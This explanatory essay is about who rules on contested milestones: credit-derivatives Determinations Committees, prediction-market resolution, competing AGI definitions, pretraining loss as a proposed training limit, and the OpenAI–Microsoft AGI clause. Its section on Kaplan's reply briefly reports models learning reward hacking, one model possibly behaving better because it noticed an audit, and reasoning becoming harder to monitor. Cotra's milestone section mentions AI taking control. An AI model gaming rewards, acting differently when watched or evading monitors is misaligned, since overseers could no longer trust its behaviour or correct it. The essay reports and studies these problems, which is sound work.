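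Buyers and sellers of credit protection sometimes disagree about whether a credit event has happened. Until 2009, each buyer had to persuade its own seller that one had. Many firms had bought protection from one party and sold it to another, so a single refusal to pay could hold up a chain of settlements. Five regional Determinations Committees now rule for everyone who trades on the standard terms. The law firm Linklaters reviewed the committees for the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, and reported in *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024) that everyone it consulted wanted a binding process of some kind.

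### How the committees reach a ruling

Any party to a relevant swap, or a clearing house that handles the contracts, can submit a question. At least one voting member must agree to consider it, or two if the questioner wants to stay anonymous. If too few members agree within two business days, the committee rejects the question, but buyers can still pursue claims against their own sellers.

Each committee has seats for ten voting dealers and five voting investors. The dealers are mostly banks with high trading volumes, and the investors are funds that meet a size requirement. The seats are hard to fill, and in April 2024 most committees had nine dealers and three investors. Members apply the contract's definition of a credit event to public information, and they have no power to decide whether a credit event would be good or bad for the market.

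A ruling either way needs 80% of the votes. If neither side gets that, three independent experts read written arguments, hear both sides and choose the better answer, and their choice binds the market.

The 80% rule makes it hard for a few interested members to force a result. In the earlier example of nine members, two of whom vote yes whatever the evidence, the rule would require eight votes and cut the chance of a false declaration from 35% to 0.4%. Two members can still block a correct ruling, but that only sends the question to people outside the committee.

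The committees publish each member's vote, and they are usually quick. Of the 142 questions from the five years before the review, they answered about 20% within a week and 57% within 30 days. A few took several months.

### Greece, from no to yes in eight days

In early 2012 Greece asked private holders of its bonds to exchange them for new ones worth much less. Under the contracts, even a large cut in what Greece owed counted as a credit event only if it bound every holder of the debt.

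On 28 February, ISDA, then the committees' secretary, announced that the committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa had accepted a question about Greece. The committee had a second question by the time it met.

On 1 March 2012, the ISDA committee unanimously answered no to two questions about Greece. The first was whether Greece had put private bondholders behind the European Central Bank, whose bonds it had exchanged separately. The second was whether Greece had made an agreement with private bondholders that amounted to a restructuring. According to ISDA's *Credit Event Has Not Occurred with Respect to Recent Questions* (2012), the central bank's treatment didn't meet the contract's definition of subordination, and the committee had received no evidence of a qualifying agreement. The committee added that the situation was still evolving and that anyone could ask again.

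By 9 March, bondholders had accepted the exchange for about 85% of the debt, according to GlobalCapital's *ISDA Confirms Greece Credit Event; USD3.2 Bln In CDS Triggered*. Greece then imposed the exchange on those who had refused, using collective action clauses, which let a large majority bind everyone else. That day the committee accepted a new question, met at 1 p.m. London time and ruled unanimously that a credit event had occurred.

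On 19 March, dealers held an auction that priced Greek bonds at 21.5% of face value. Sellers of protection had a net exposure of about $3.2 billion, so they owed about $2.5 billion, which they settled a week later.

Greece was no more solvent on 1 March than on 9 March. ISDA's *Greek Sovereign CDS Credit Event Frequently Asked Questions* (2012) denies that the committee changed its mind and attributes the different rulings to the use of the clauses. The first ruling would have badly misled anyone who read it as a verdict on Greece's finances. But the narrow criterion gave the committee a public act to look for, and it ruled on the day that act took place.

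### A split vote over Ardagh

The committee faced a harder case in 2025 with Ardagh, a packaging company. By August, holders of more than 90% of its secured and unsecured bonds had backed a plan to exchange them for new debt or shares, but the deal didn't close until 12 November. The committee had to decide whether the credit event occurred when enough holders agreed or only when the deal took effect. Jones Day's *Important Guidance On Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) reports 1,100 affected contracts with a gross value of more than $3.5 billion. Jones Day represented the committee members who favoured the earlier date.

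On 20 October four banks voted that a credit event had already occurred. Four other banks and all three investors voted no, according to the EMEA Determinations Committee's *Determinations Committee Decision* (2025). Seven votes out of 11 (64%) was too small a majority to decide the question, so it went to three outside experts. In December all three experts agreed with the four banks that had voted yes.

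The lawyers for the no side had argued that an agreement doesn't bind all holders while significant conditions remain, although the committee could ignore formalities. In the External Review Panel's *Decision* (2025), the experts complained that this test had come in six formulations, and that a committee often couldn't know which conditions were outstanding. They ruled that all holders are bound once enough of them have made a binding agreement, whatever conditions remain. They recognized that this could one day produce a credit event, and so a payout, over a restructuring that never goes ahead. In effect, they accepted that risk to get a criterion that people could apply predictably.

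The experts also declined to rely on the committees' earlier rulings, partly because the published information about them was "necessarily skeletal". A body that rarely explains its rulings can operate for years without setting precedents others can use.

### Do members vote for their own positions?

In 2015 the legal scholar Dan Awrey called the committees' conflicts of interest a potentially fatal flaw. He warned that dealers might trade votes or "vote their book", meaning vote for whichever answer made their own contracts pay.

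The rules have required members to keep written policies on conflicts of interest since 2016, and lawyers now cast the votes instead of traders. ISDA's review still found large gaps. The lawyers are allowed to know how much their firm stands to gain, and traders are allowed to lobby them on how to vote. A member can step aside over a conflict only if the borrower is the member itself or an affiliate. The committees' secretary doesn't check whether members follow their own policies. Several members told Linklaters that their own rules were stricter, but other traders can't confirm this.

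There is little evidence that members vote this way. One person told the reviewers that the suspicion was "relatively widely held" but probably wrong. ISDA had asked Linklaters not to examine whether past rulings were correct, so the review mainly records what people in the market believe.

The committees publish members' votes but not their trading positions, so the votes alone don't show whether members acted out of self-interest. All three investors voted no on Ardagh, which could reflect their reading of the contract or their trading positions. Most rulings are unanimous, but this is only weak reassurance, because the review also heard that members are reluctant to dissent in case others accuse them of self-interest. A regulator with access to trading records could compare votes with positions across many rulings.

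Defenders of the committees argue that the people who understand the contracts are the ones with money at stake. They add that a firm that bends a definition in its favor may later lose money under the same definition. Some of those consulted feared that independent members would be "bamboozled".

The Ardagh review suggests this fear is exaggerated, at least when outsiders hear specialists argue both sides. The three outside experts gave detailed reasons and rejected one of the winning side's two main arguments. They were less confident about how the market works. When the lawyers disagreed about whether an early or a late trigger serves traders better, the experts said they couldn't reach an informed view without data or expert evidence.

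It can also be hard to find specialists with no connection to a dispute. *Written Materials in Support of the “No” Position* (Weiniger, Firth and colleagues, 2025) shows that Simon Firth of Linklaters, who led the review, was among the lawyers for the no side. His involvement doesn't make the review unreliable, but a new field such as AI evaluation may have even fewer experts to choose from.

### Reforms since 2023

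Linklaters recommended adding independent members with votes, such as retired judges, and letting a committee refer hard questions to an independent panel before voting. It also recommended outside audits of how members manage conflicts of interest. IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025) reports that financial regulators would remove the interested firms altogether.

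The changes so far have been more modest. City AM's *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* lists the members for 2026, and the voting members are still banks and funds. In July 2025 the committees handed control of their rules to a new Governance Committee of 18 firms. Several firms sit on both bodies, but according to ISDA's *Strengthening DC Governance* (2025), they must send different people to each. In June 2026 ISDA and the Governance Committee chose S&P Global Market Intelligence to run the process.

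In April 2026 the Governance Committee put three draft changes out for public comment. One would make committees consider questions about widely traded borrowers without waiting for a member to agree. Another would let them adjust some rules during a live case, and the third would have them publish fuller reasons. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026) would leave dissenting views out of those reasons unless the voting members unanimously agreed to include them. Leaving out dissents seems a mistake so soon after Ardagh, where the dissenters turned out to have the better answer.

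The Governance Committee is also reconsidering the rule that evidence must be public. A borrower can default on terms that only its lenders have seen, and a committee may then be unable to declare the default. The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's *Resolutions in Lieu of Meeting* (July 2026) ordered a draft rule that would let committees use confidential information where the law and the documents allow it. Linklaters had suggested another remedy, a ruling of "not proven", which would name the missing evidence and let anyone reopen the question by supplying it. The IPC could have used a similar ruling for the besieged towns it was unable to classify.

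### Who settles a bet

Forecasting sites also have to rule on whether events have happened. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event occurs, so a price of 12 cents implies a chance of about 12%. Kalshi decides the outcome itself, using the source named in the contract's rules. Metaculus collects forecasts without taking bets, and its staff resolve the questions.

Polymarket uses an outside system called UMA to settle bets. An approved account proposes an answer and puts up a deposit. If nobody challenges the answer within a short period, it stands. If challenges continue, the holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, and people with more tokens get more votes. Voters on the losing side forfeit a little of their stake. The penalty is meant to discourage careless voting, but it also rewards people for guessing how the majority will vote, which may differ from the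 correct answer under the rules.

In 2025 traders traded more than $200 million on a Polymarket question about whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in late June in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. The rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting, and the market resolved to "no" after a series of challenges. More evidence about his clothes would not have settled the dispute, because everyone had seen the same photographs.

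A smaller dispute that March raised the problem of conflicts of interest. About $7 million had been traded on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Token holders resolved the question as yes, although the two countries didn't sign a deal until 30 April. Traders accused one large holder of casting about a quarter of the votes through several accounts. Polymarket conceded that the result contradicted its clarification of the rules but gave no refunds. Like members of a Determinations Committee, token holders can have money on the question they judge, but they don't have to vote under their own names.

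### Betting on an announcement of AGI

Polymarket has a market on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027. It resolves as yes if the company or an official representative "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence", according to the rules in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. Information from OpenAI is the primary source, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* points out that the rules contain no tie-break if the sources disagree. It listed the chance of a yes at 12% in early June 2026, when only about $78,000 had been traded.

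Greg Brockman's remarks of September 2026 show the weakness of this wording. He is an official representative, but he was stating a personal belief. The fallback doesn't help much because reporters disagreed about what OpenAI had claimed. Traders on either side could cite the rules in good faith. The question could have avoided this ambiguity by requiring a written statement on OpenAI's website that a named system is AGI.

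Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* has a stricter source requirement, since its outcome is "verified from OpenAI". Its prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The 15% is too close to Polymarket's 12% to show that the wording mattered, especially as the prices may come from different days.

Despite Solflare's title, neither question requires an AI system to do anything. OpenAI could make both resolve as yes by issuing a press release, or as no by staying silent about a system that everyone else considered AGI. Prices therefore depend on the company's incentives as well as its technology, and those incentives can shift when a contract changes, as OpenAI's contract with Microsoft did.

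Suppose a trader thinks OpenAI has a 40% chance of building AGI before 2028. The trader also thinks the company has a 50% chance of announcing AGI if it succeeds and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The chance of an announcement is then 26%, which matches Solflare's price. A second trader thinks OpenAI has only a 10% chance of building AGI by then, but an 80% chance of announcing it if it succeeds and a 20% chance if it doesn't. That also comes to 26%. The two traders would agree on the price even though the first thinks AGI is four times as likely.

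### Betting on what a system can do

Two long-running Metaculus questions try to define the capability itself. The one on "weakly general" AI asks when a single system will be able to do all of the following:

- pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human
- score at least 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns
- match a strong student on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam
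- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play

The other question, on the first "general AI system", requires the system to pass a longer and more adversarial Turing test, score highly on exams and programming problems, and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, given suitable robotic hardware.

Forecasters have generally expected the second milestone several years after the first. Part of that gap comes from the model car requirement, because robotics has lagged behind other kinds of AI. A system that could prove famous theorems but couldn't assemble the car correctly would not count. If Metaculus removed that condition, the forecast date for "general AI" would probably move earlier, even if forecasters' expectations of AI's abilities stayed the same.

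These criteria take the decision away from OpenAI's press office, but someone still has to apply them. The weaker question describes its Turing test by reference to the Loebner Prize, last held in 2019, so Metaculus staff would have to judge whether a system could have won a discontinued contest. Developers also have little reason to run this exact combination of tests, so a system could meet every condition for months before anyone demonstrated it. Forecasters would then be predicting the date of the demonstration as much as the date of the ability.

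## Whether tests of AI systems give one verdict

Both Metaculus questions are about general AI, but a system could meet the criteria for the first question years before it meets those for the second. Researchers disagree in a similar way about how to define AGI. More test results won't necessarily end the disagreement, because many of their definitions require measuring different things.

### What the definitions measure

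Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts the best-known definitions into five families.

Under the most popular family of definitions, a system is AGI if it matches or beats people across a wide range of mental tasks. Someone who finds a chatbot better than the average person at writing, coding and analysis may conclude that AGI is already here. Economic definitions, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, require a system to be able to do most paid work.

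A third approach uses levels. Google DeepMind's scale separately grades how well a system performs and how many kinds of task it can handle. Google DeepMind placed the leading language models of the time at the first level, "Emerging AGI". Psychometric definitions use the abilities that psychologists distinguish in humans, such as reasoning and memory. One, proposed by 33 authors, defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult across these abilities. They found that AI was strong on knowledge but very poor at storing long-term memories.

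The researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills on unfamiliar tasks, rather than by how well it performs. Under this definition, a system that did a thousand jobs well could still score badly if it needed enormous amounts of training for each. His ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that people find easy, but the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of the private set.

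Wording matters even among criteria of the same kind. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which AI experts gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same odds on full automation of labour only by 2116. Those forecasts are now out of date, but the 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions should worry anyone drafting a criterion.

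### One claim, five answers

Aguilera Briones then tested against each family the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition measures | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Yes |
| Economic substitution | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers |
| Levels of ability | No |
| Psychometric profile | No |
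| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |

The framework, called DAF-AGI, also grades how well each definition would settle a dispute. It has five criteria:

1. Competent people could agree on the result of a test.
2. The definition requires breadth, and nobody can change the range of tasks after seeing how a system did.
3. It specifies whether the system must set its own goals.
4. It specifies the standard, such as the median adult or an expert in the field.
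5. It keeps the same meaning over time, and any revision applies only to later results.

The task-performance definition got a "partial" on the first criterion and a "low" on the next three, and Aguilera Briones judged it unstable on the fifth. It lets the person making the claim choose both the tasks and the people the system is compared with. The only family of definitions under which the claim held was therefore badly suited to settling whether it was true. OpenAI's charter definition did somewhat better, with a "partial" on all five criteria.

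A separate audit records who wrote a definition, who gains from a ruling, who certifies that a system meets the definition, who can check or appeal the result, and who may revise the wording. Aguilera Briones doesn't score the audit, arguing that a financial interest doesn't make a definition wrong. OpenAI, for example, wrote the charter definition and would benefit from meeting it.

The exercise has serious limits. One author chose the definitions, sorted them, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and nobody has checked whether a second scorer would agree. The wording of the claim also partly determined the result, because a claim about outperforming people on many tasks nearly restates the task-performance definition. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the three refusals may not hold for newer systems.

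The grades are also based on the assumption that a definition is meant to settle disputes. Aguilera Briones accepts that a definition meant to trigger early protection could reasonably allow more false alarms. The cost rule implies the same when a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm.

### Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a later test in Chollet's series, puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions. The system has to explore, work out the goal and plan its actions. The AGI Society reports two scores that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gave GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software for connecting models to the test. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, so it had less need to work out its plan again each turn.

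If a committee had set its cutoff at 85%, its choice of software would have decided the ruling. To find out what Astra can do, the committee should use the 99.9% score. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so letting Astra do the same makes the comparison with them fairer. The case for using the higher score is even stronger for a dangerous ability, because an attacker would use whichever setup worked best. The 62.7% score is more useful for comparing developers, since it comes from a setup that treats every company's model alike.

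The committee should choose between them before anyone runs the test. Otherwise a developer could try twenty setups and submit the best result, or supply software containing hints about the puzzles. A workable rule would allow any setup that ordinary customers can use and that contains no information about the test. The committee could then run the test itself and publish both scores.

ARC Prize cautions that even a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI. It also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels. Counting actions comes closer to what Chollet means by efficiency, but it leaves out whatever Astra learned in training.

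### Older tests and missing results

The AGI Society compared Astra with proposals going back to Alan Turing's imitation game, the original Turing test. Many entries in the comparison don't contain a new result. For the imitation game, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some other proposed parts of general intelligence. For example, Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, so a language model would need a robot to attempt it.

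The available results are uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. An average of these scores would depend mostly on which tests someone chose to include.

A committee must also be clear about which system it is judging. Around the time of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is evidence about what OpenAI can build, but not about whether Astra could have found it.

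Gary Marcus responded to Jensen Huang's declaration by pointing to a test he had devised with Miles Brundage, which requires a system to complete eight of ten tasks. Some of the tasks are fairly easy to check, such as converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can verify. Three require work of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel calibre. A system that completed the other seven would still need one of these three to pass, so the verdict could depend on someone's opinion of how good a novel is.

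### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed an indicator that needs no exam questions. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers can then measure how well it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₜ) / t

perplexity = e^loss

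Here *t* is the number of tokens in the text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is the same as log-perplexity. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better prediction.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued on 22 November that developers should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own figures, which would normally interest competitors. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

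The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the advantages Pachocki sees in using loss as a measure: it summarises broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as ordinary benchmarks, and can serve as a warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure loss before the next stage of training, which may carry its own risks.

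Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

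That could happen soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November. At the faster rate, loss would fall from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, because OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text from its own codebase.

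Under the proposal, someone has to determine when a model has reached the limit and, separately, when monitoring is good enough to lift it. The first determination is mostly arithmetic once everyone agrees on the text, but the second could be as contentious as a ruling on AGI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover support even a simple version of the limit, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates it, and note that Pachocki doesn't specify an adjudicator (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

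### Kaplan's counterexamples

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's losses in return and called loss an excellent research tool. His main objection to using loss as a limit is that it does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well.

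Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

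The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so Claude's much lower figures don't mean it predicts text better. Only the comparisons within each company matter. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A declaring body could therefore treat a very low loss as a reason to investigate, but not a high loss as reassurance.

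Other evidence supports Kaplan on this. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved greatly. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked reasoning models from different families by loss and compared that ranking with the models' performance. The rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers' own indicators achieved 0.81.

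A cap on loss might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this result carried over to the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. It might not, because companies under a cap would put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover.

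Kaplan thinks this extra effort could be dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. He also reports that four recent Claude models misbehaved less in automated audits as their pretraining got stronger, with scores falling from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. He calls this evidence preliminary. It is weak because the strongest model was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the audit. Kaplan also concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

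### Gaming and tokenizers

A rule that set a minimum loss would give developers a reason to make a model look worse than it is, whereas they usually have a reason to make it look better. Suppose the minimum is 0.75 and a model has a loss of 0.70. If its developer made it put a tenth of its probability on nonsense, every correct token would get 90% of its former probability, and the loss would rise by 0.105 to about 0.81. The model would then comply without losing anything it had learned, and the developer could undo the change afterwards.

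An auditor would probably catch a trick that crude. Larsen and colleagues mention another: a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text. Subtler methods include changing how training winds down or adding a second training objective. Kaplan points out that these do almost no commercial harm, because nobody buys a model for its pretraining loss. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might need to train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Even then, they could struggle to tell gaming from a genuine change of method, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

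Companies' losses are hard to compare even if everyone is honest, because loss is an average per token and each company's *tokenizer* splits text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 75. If the first company's tokenizer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second's splits it into 125, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would have put Anthropic's models closer to being stopped.

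This problem has a fairly simple solution, and OpenAI staff were quick to say that they could adjust for it. Taylor and McCoy give the correction for perplexity:

adjusted perplexity of B = (perplexity of B)^(tokens B uses / tokens A uses)

For loss, this means multiplying by the ratio of token counts, so the second company's 0.60 becomes 0.60 × 1.25 = 0.75. When Taylor and McCoy compared 18 models on the same text, the largest correction raised a model's perplexity by 21.6%. The companies would also have to use the same text, which they don't do now. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared dataset.

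Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three other measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He argues that a capability score is harder to fake, because a company would have to make its product worse or lie. It also doesn't obviously favour Anthropic, whose best released model scored 179.4 on its index, against 176.4 for OpenAI's.

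But Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in a public one. A committee using the index would have to choose between setups, as it did with Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of dramatic predictions about AI, argue that no test could fix the problem. *AGI is not a milestone*, which they wrote in 2025 after people disagreed about whether OpenAI's o3 was AGI, contrasts AGI with the first nuclear weapon. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and it changed the world almost at once. They don't expect AGI to be obvious. They also don't expect it to be immediately important, since businesses can take decades to reorganise around a new technology.

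They argue that every kind of definition of AGI fails. Definitions based on impact, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, depend on the world as much as on the system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, which no laboratory test can settle. Definitions based on a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands, are hard to apply because those workings are hard to observe. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to improve the scores without making the system more useful. They conclude that anyone who cares about AGI's effects can identify it only in retrospect.

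The argument about impact is persuasive for AGI but applies less to narrow milestones. The hypothetical X-ray panel could test its system on three months of the hospital's own patients. Nobody could run a comparable test on most of the jobs in an economy until employers had adopted the system.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they say that a declaration would have no implications for businesses or policymakers. Companies can make it matter by writing AGI into a contract, however arbitrary the threshold. They also accept that AI might one day improve itself without limit, and they recommend early warning systems for that. But they object that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger, since a system could meet one and be nowhere near able to improve itself, or could improve itself without meeting one. That is a good reason to declare a more specific milestone than AGI.

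### A narrower milestone

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who analysed OpenAI's losses, also tries to avoid the term AGI. In January 2026 she proposed a different milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. It would be reached when a population of AI systems was self-sufficient, meaning that the systems could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain power stations, mine raw materials and manufacture chips.

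Cotra chose this milestone because AI systems that killed everyone would also destroy themselves unless they were self-sufficient. The milestone also exposes disagreements that vaguer language hides. She thought a self-sufficient AI population would more likely than not exist within ten years, and expected many people who believe AGI is already here to find this absurd.

Cotra's definition depends on what people have built as well as what AI can do. AI might be able to run a power station, but the milestone wouldn't be met if humans still did the physical work and the AI had no way to replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor would say the definition describes the world rather than an AI system. Cotra sees this as an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work quickly once they can.

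The milestone would make a poor trigger for safeguards. Cotra herself warns against waiting for it, since AI could take control while still relying on people for physical tasks. She also expects a period when humans do only a few jobs in the supply chain and nobody is sure whether AI could do those too. A committee could reduce that uncertainty by asking companies to run a chip factory or a power station for a month without human workers. If something broke down and the AI couldn't repair it, that would be strong evidence against self-sufficiency. A successful month would not show whether the AI could replace the factory's machines when they wore out.

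## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

In July 2019 OpenAI and Microsoft included an AGI clause in a contract. The clause affected what Microsoft could use and, later, how long OpenAI would have to pay Microsoft. The companies changed the criterion for AGI, who would declare it and the consequences before abandoning the clause in April 2026. Nobody is known to have made a ruling under any version.

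### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

The definition came from OpenAI's 2018 charter. In it, OpenAI also committed to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but the charter doesn't specify who would estimate that chance.

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract became public in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (*Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). OpenAI's charter uses the plural "systems",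 so a collection of specialised programs might arguably meet the charter's definition but not the contract's.

OpenAI's website used to say that "the board determines when we've attained AGI," a passage quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*. The board belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit parent and had six members in November 2023, according to Fanatical Futurist (2023). If the board declared AGI, Microsoft's licence wouldn't cover the new system, and OpenAI could offer it to anyone or to no one. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from a declaration, while Microsoft would benefit if the board decided AGI had not been attained. Fortune (2025) reports that people saw the board's power as leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

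The definition didn't specify what evidence the board needed or how to measure "most". Suppose an AI outperforms people at 60% of the tasks they are paid for, but those tasks account for only 40% of wages. It meets the definition if "most" refers to tasks but not if it refers to wages. The board could have chosen either reading after seeing the results.

OpenAI's board might also have struggled to learn of research results promptly. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch in 2022 from social media, according to GeekWire, though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, maintained that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

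The board's independence from Microsoft was doubtful too. After the directors fired Altman in November 2023, he negotiated his return and a new board while exchanging text messages with Microsoft executives. Microsoft had no board seat, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Altman which candidates they opposed. Microsoft had the most to lose from an AGI declaration, so it was helping to screen the people who could make a decision against its interests, although its executives may not have been thinking about AGI.

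### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, the technology publication The Information reported a much more concrete criterion, based on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, as Willison relates, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

There was a maximum because OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested. A profit test of roughly that size would have protected Microsoft's access until OpenAI could afford to pay Microsoft in full.

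That is a reasonable way to protect an investor, but it measures commercial success. An excellent advertising product might pass, and a system as able as any human might fail because competitors had driven down prices. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that the test left OpenAI more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI.

The evidence would have been accounts and sales forecasts. The reported wording requires only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI might not have had to earn them first. Someone would then have had to decide whether a forecast was believable. In 2025, OpenAI was losing money on revenue of a little over $20 billion.

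It is also unclear how the profit test fitted with the board's power to decide. The board may still have made the ruling but lost most of its discretion. If The Information was right, OpenAI had one definition of AGI on its website in late 2023 and another in a private agreement.

### The expert panel of October 2025

By 2025, both chief executives were disparaging the term AGI. According to The Decoder, Nadella was dismissive in February of companies declaring for themselves that they had reached AGI, and Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August.

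OpenAI and Microsoft reopened the clause when OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, a change the 2019 agreement let Microsoft block. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it didn't finish the conversion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. In September they announced a non-binding memorandum in a statement that gave no terms (Microsoft, 2025). They signed the final agreement in October.

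*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) summarizes terms under which OpenAI would declare AGI and an "independent expert panel" would then verify the declaration. The summary provides no way for Microsoft or the panel to start the process. GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration itself, which does not match the published terms.

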